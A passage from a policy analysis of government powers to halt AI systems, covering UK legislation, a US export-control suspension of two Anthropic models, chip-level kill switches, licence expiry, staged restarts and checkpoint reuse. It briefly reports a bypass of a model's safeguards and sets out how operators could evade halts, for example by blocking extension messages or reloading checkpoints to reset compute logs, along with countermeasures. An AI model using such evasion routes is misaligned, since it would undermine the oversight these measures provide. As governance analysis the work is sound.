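The House of Commons had not considered NC12 by 3 June 2026. Peers called for similar emergency powers in September (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). Ministers seemed undecided at first. Howse reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security (2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*).

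A week later, the government opposed a kill switch. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes a BBC report in which the Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" because blocking a model in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that switching off access would do little to protect the UK from systems built in the United States.

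This is a good argument against relying on a British switch to deal with a foreign model. It is much weaker when the dangerous system runs in a British data centre, since shutting down the data centre would stop the system's work there. The same reasoning also supports an international halt power, which neither the government nor NC12 proposed.

In October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that officials were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and would explore how British hardware expertise could help verify claims about AI systems. On 19 October, the government proposed its own amendment to the bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the aim is to understand how AI security incidents occur and prevent repeats, with detailed regulations and a consultation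 to follow.

In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objected that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and impose sanctions. Smith wrote on 24 October that the bill had reached its last substantive stage for amendments, and that the following Monday would probably be Parliament's only real chance to examine the clause.

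### A halt by export law in June 2026

The United States had already made a company withdraw two models at short notice, under a law meant for another purpose. In June 2026, the government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass the safeguards of Anthropic's model Fable 5. Without them, the model would find security flaws in software and show how to exploit them. In response, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, Mythos 5.

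The order restricted access only for foreign nationals. But Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. A narrow order can also become a general halt at a shared data centre.

The department lifted the controls later in June, Roll Call reports, and Anthropic then restored access to the models. Until then, American users had no access either, although the order did not target them. If the order had lasted only 24 hours and needed wider approval to continue, officials would have had to consider that side effect on the second day.

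The episode is good evidence that a government can stop a widely used model without any control on the chips, as long as the company cooperates. Anthropic knew where its models were running and had a strong reason to obey a department that could punish it. A government couldn't count on the same cooperation from a company that had hidden a training run. The case also shows why the choice of legal power matters. Lieu's office complained that the department had to "awkwardly use an export law". A power designed for emergencies could at least set out who decides, how long the order lasts and how to appeal.

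### Abuse, coercion and attack

Nvidia opposes building such powers into chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in an August 2025 company blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, that a built-in kill switch is a flaw the chip's owner cannot remove, and that hackers and hostile states would look for a way to use it. His example was the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that gave the government a way to read messages. Researchers found security flaws in it. Reber did not object to features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the user controls them. Nvidia also had commercial reasons to object, since Chinese regulators had summoned it days earlier over suspected backdoors in a chip it sold in China.

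Reber's argument is strongest against a switch that lets whoever holds a single key halt every chip for as long as they like. Shared control and expiry greatly reduce that danger. Under the scheme with three signatures, a thief would have to steal three governments' keys to stop 5% of the fleet for a day. But neither measure protects against a flaw in the guarantee processor that lets an attacker bypass the signature check. The main defence against such a flaw is to publish the design so that outside experts can look for problems before anyone installs the processor, though attackers can read the design too.

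A government with valid keys could also misuse them, for instance against a company that had criticised it. *International Security Applications* proposes several safeguards:

- States could commit themselves, in ordinary law or even in their constitutions, to use the system only against genuine threats to international security.
- The controls would go only on specialised AI chips, never on people's phones or computers.
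- Any one of several major states could license a chip, so that disabling it would require all of them to refuse.

The licensing safeguard protects users well, but it would let a single state keep a dangerous run going. The legal commitments are only as reliable as the courts that enforce them. Publishing every order would help with either approach, because a government would have to defend its orders to the others.

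The threat of a halt may be enough to coerce a country. If its hospitals and banks run on chips that foreigners can halt, it has a reason to give way in an unrelated dispute. A paper on the June export order, announced by the University of Surrey, calls this risk the "foreign kill switch". The paper advises mid-sized countries to run frontier AI on their own territory and to negotiate guarantees of access between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. Running a model locally would not help if a foreign quorum could still halt the chips, so a country in that position would want a seat on the quorum.

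An expiry date protects the victim of coercion when it ends a halt, but helps the coercer when it ends permission to run the chips. Suppose three blocs govern the chips, which lock unless two of the blocs sign to extend the current rules. Any two could then refuse to sign and make demands of the third. *International Security Applications* considers a worse case, in which a state finds a way to disable the controls on its own chips and then withholds its signature, so that only its rivals' chips lock. The study notes that some people might welcome a veto for each major power, since AI development could then continue only with the consent of all of them.

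Governments could reassure one another with limits that no later update can remove. The simplest is a ratchet, under which new rules can only be more permissive than the old ones. Designers could achieve this by not forcing anyone to update, because owners would install only the versions that gave them more freedom. A ratchet would prevent abusive restrictions from being added later, but also a halt power after the first serious accident. Chips would therefore need the halt power from the start, with the maximum length and size of a halt fixed in the same way.

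Such numerical limits are realistic because a chip can check that an order lasts no more than 24 hours. A technical test for a principle such as "no rule may disadvantage a particular state" would be far harder to write. However, any limit of this kind makes flaws in the protected code harder to patch.

*International Security Applications* adds that governments convinced of a nuclear-scale danger will impose some kind of oversight anyway, and that flexHEG could make that oversight more open and more widely shared. This argument is stronger for verification than for halts. If chips only provided evidence of what they had done, and states responded to violations by other means, nobody would gain a new power to stop the chips. Such an agreement would avoid most of Nvidia's objection, but a state that discovered a dangerous run would have to rely on pressure or retaliation to end it.

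### What happens when a halt expires

An operator can keep a 24-hour halt from being extended by blocking the extension message. Licences prevent this if they last 24 hours and the authority stops renewing them when it orders the halt, because every licence will have expired by the time the halt ends. If five governments have signed an extension, the licensing service keeps refusing renewal, and the chips stay halted even if the operator blocks the message. If they haven't, the service issues new licences shortly before the halt ends, and the chips restart when it does.

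This works only if the halt lasts at least as long as the licences. After a 24-hour halt, a chip with a fresh 90-day licence could run for another 89 days. The licences must also expire after a set time rather than a set number of cycles, because a halted chip might still have its unused cycles when the halt ends.

The drawback is that an innocent operator also needs a new licence to restart. If the licensing service fails during the halt, a one-day interruption could last longer. Sending the new licences several hours before the halt ends, marked as valid only from its end, could give operators some protection.

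### Restarting in stages

When a halt covers much of the fleet, ending it everywhere at once can cause a second outage. If each chip draws a kilowatt more when working than when halted, restarting a million of them adds a gigawatt of electricity demand within seconds, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. All training runs would load their checkpoints at once, and all guarantee processors would request new encryption keys. A rush of restarting programs slowed Google Cloud's recovery in June 2025. If a faulty rule caused the halt and the repair is also faulty, the whole fleet could fail again.

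The authority could instead divide the fleet into ten groups and restart one every ten minutes. The last group would wait 90 minutes and the average chip 45, which would cost $1.5 million in rent. This is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of another 24-hour outage by more than about three percentage points, since such an outage would cost $48 million. Essential services should restart early, but after a few less important clusters that serve as a test. All the chips in one training run need to be in the same group, since the run can't continue without all of them.

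The authority sends no release message when a halt expires, so the original order has to include the restart schedule. The order could give each cluster a different expiry time, spread over the 90 minutes after the first 24 hours. The clusters would then restart in stages even if the authority had lost contact with them.

Chips halted because of what they were doing should not restart on a timetable alone. After an attack by AI agents, responders should first remove any accounts and programs that the agents left on other systems, or the restarted agents may carry on from where they stopped. The review that NC12 requires would serve this purpose, but it has no deadline, so a slow official could keep an innocent operator shut down without ever deciding to. A review that expired unless a quorum extended it would put the burden of prolonging the shutdown on the authority.

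### When a dangerous run resumes from its checkpoint

When a halt order expires, a developer can also resume a run that everyone agrees was dangerous. The developer still has the checkpoint, and the log that counts a chip's operations resets to zero when the chip restarts. Without further protection, a developer could train up to the limit of 10^26 operations, save a checkpoint, restart the chips and load the checkpoint as if it were ordinary data. The guarantee processors would then record a new run with no prior computation.

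Petrie and Aarne propose that chips use a large file from outside the cluster only if an auditor has confirmed that it is, for example, human-written text, or if a fixed time has passed since somebody first registered its fingerprint. They estimate that with a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 operations by repeated restarts. (Ten runs have nine waits between them, which add up to 27 months.) The chips could accept small amounts of unexplained data without delay, as long as they kept a running total. A checkpoint would be too large to get in this way, since the weights of the largest Llama 3 model take up about 810 gigabytes.

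A three-month wait would seriously harm a developer whose run had stopped by mistake. But Petrie and Aarne would also let the guarantee processor attach a signed copy of the log to any data that leaves the cluster. The chips could then read from the log how much computation went into the checkpoint and resume the run immediately from the correct total.

The certificate could also help enforce a halt. It lists the chips that contributed to the checkpoint, so an order could bar all governed chips from loading any checkpoint from the halted run. If the developer removed the certificate, the file would count as unexplained data and the three-month delay would apply. The authority would then have three months to find the copies, instead of the few minutes it takes to restart a cluster. The developer could still load the checkpoint immediately on chips without a guarantee processor.
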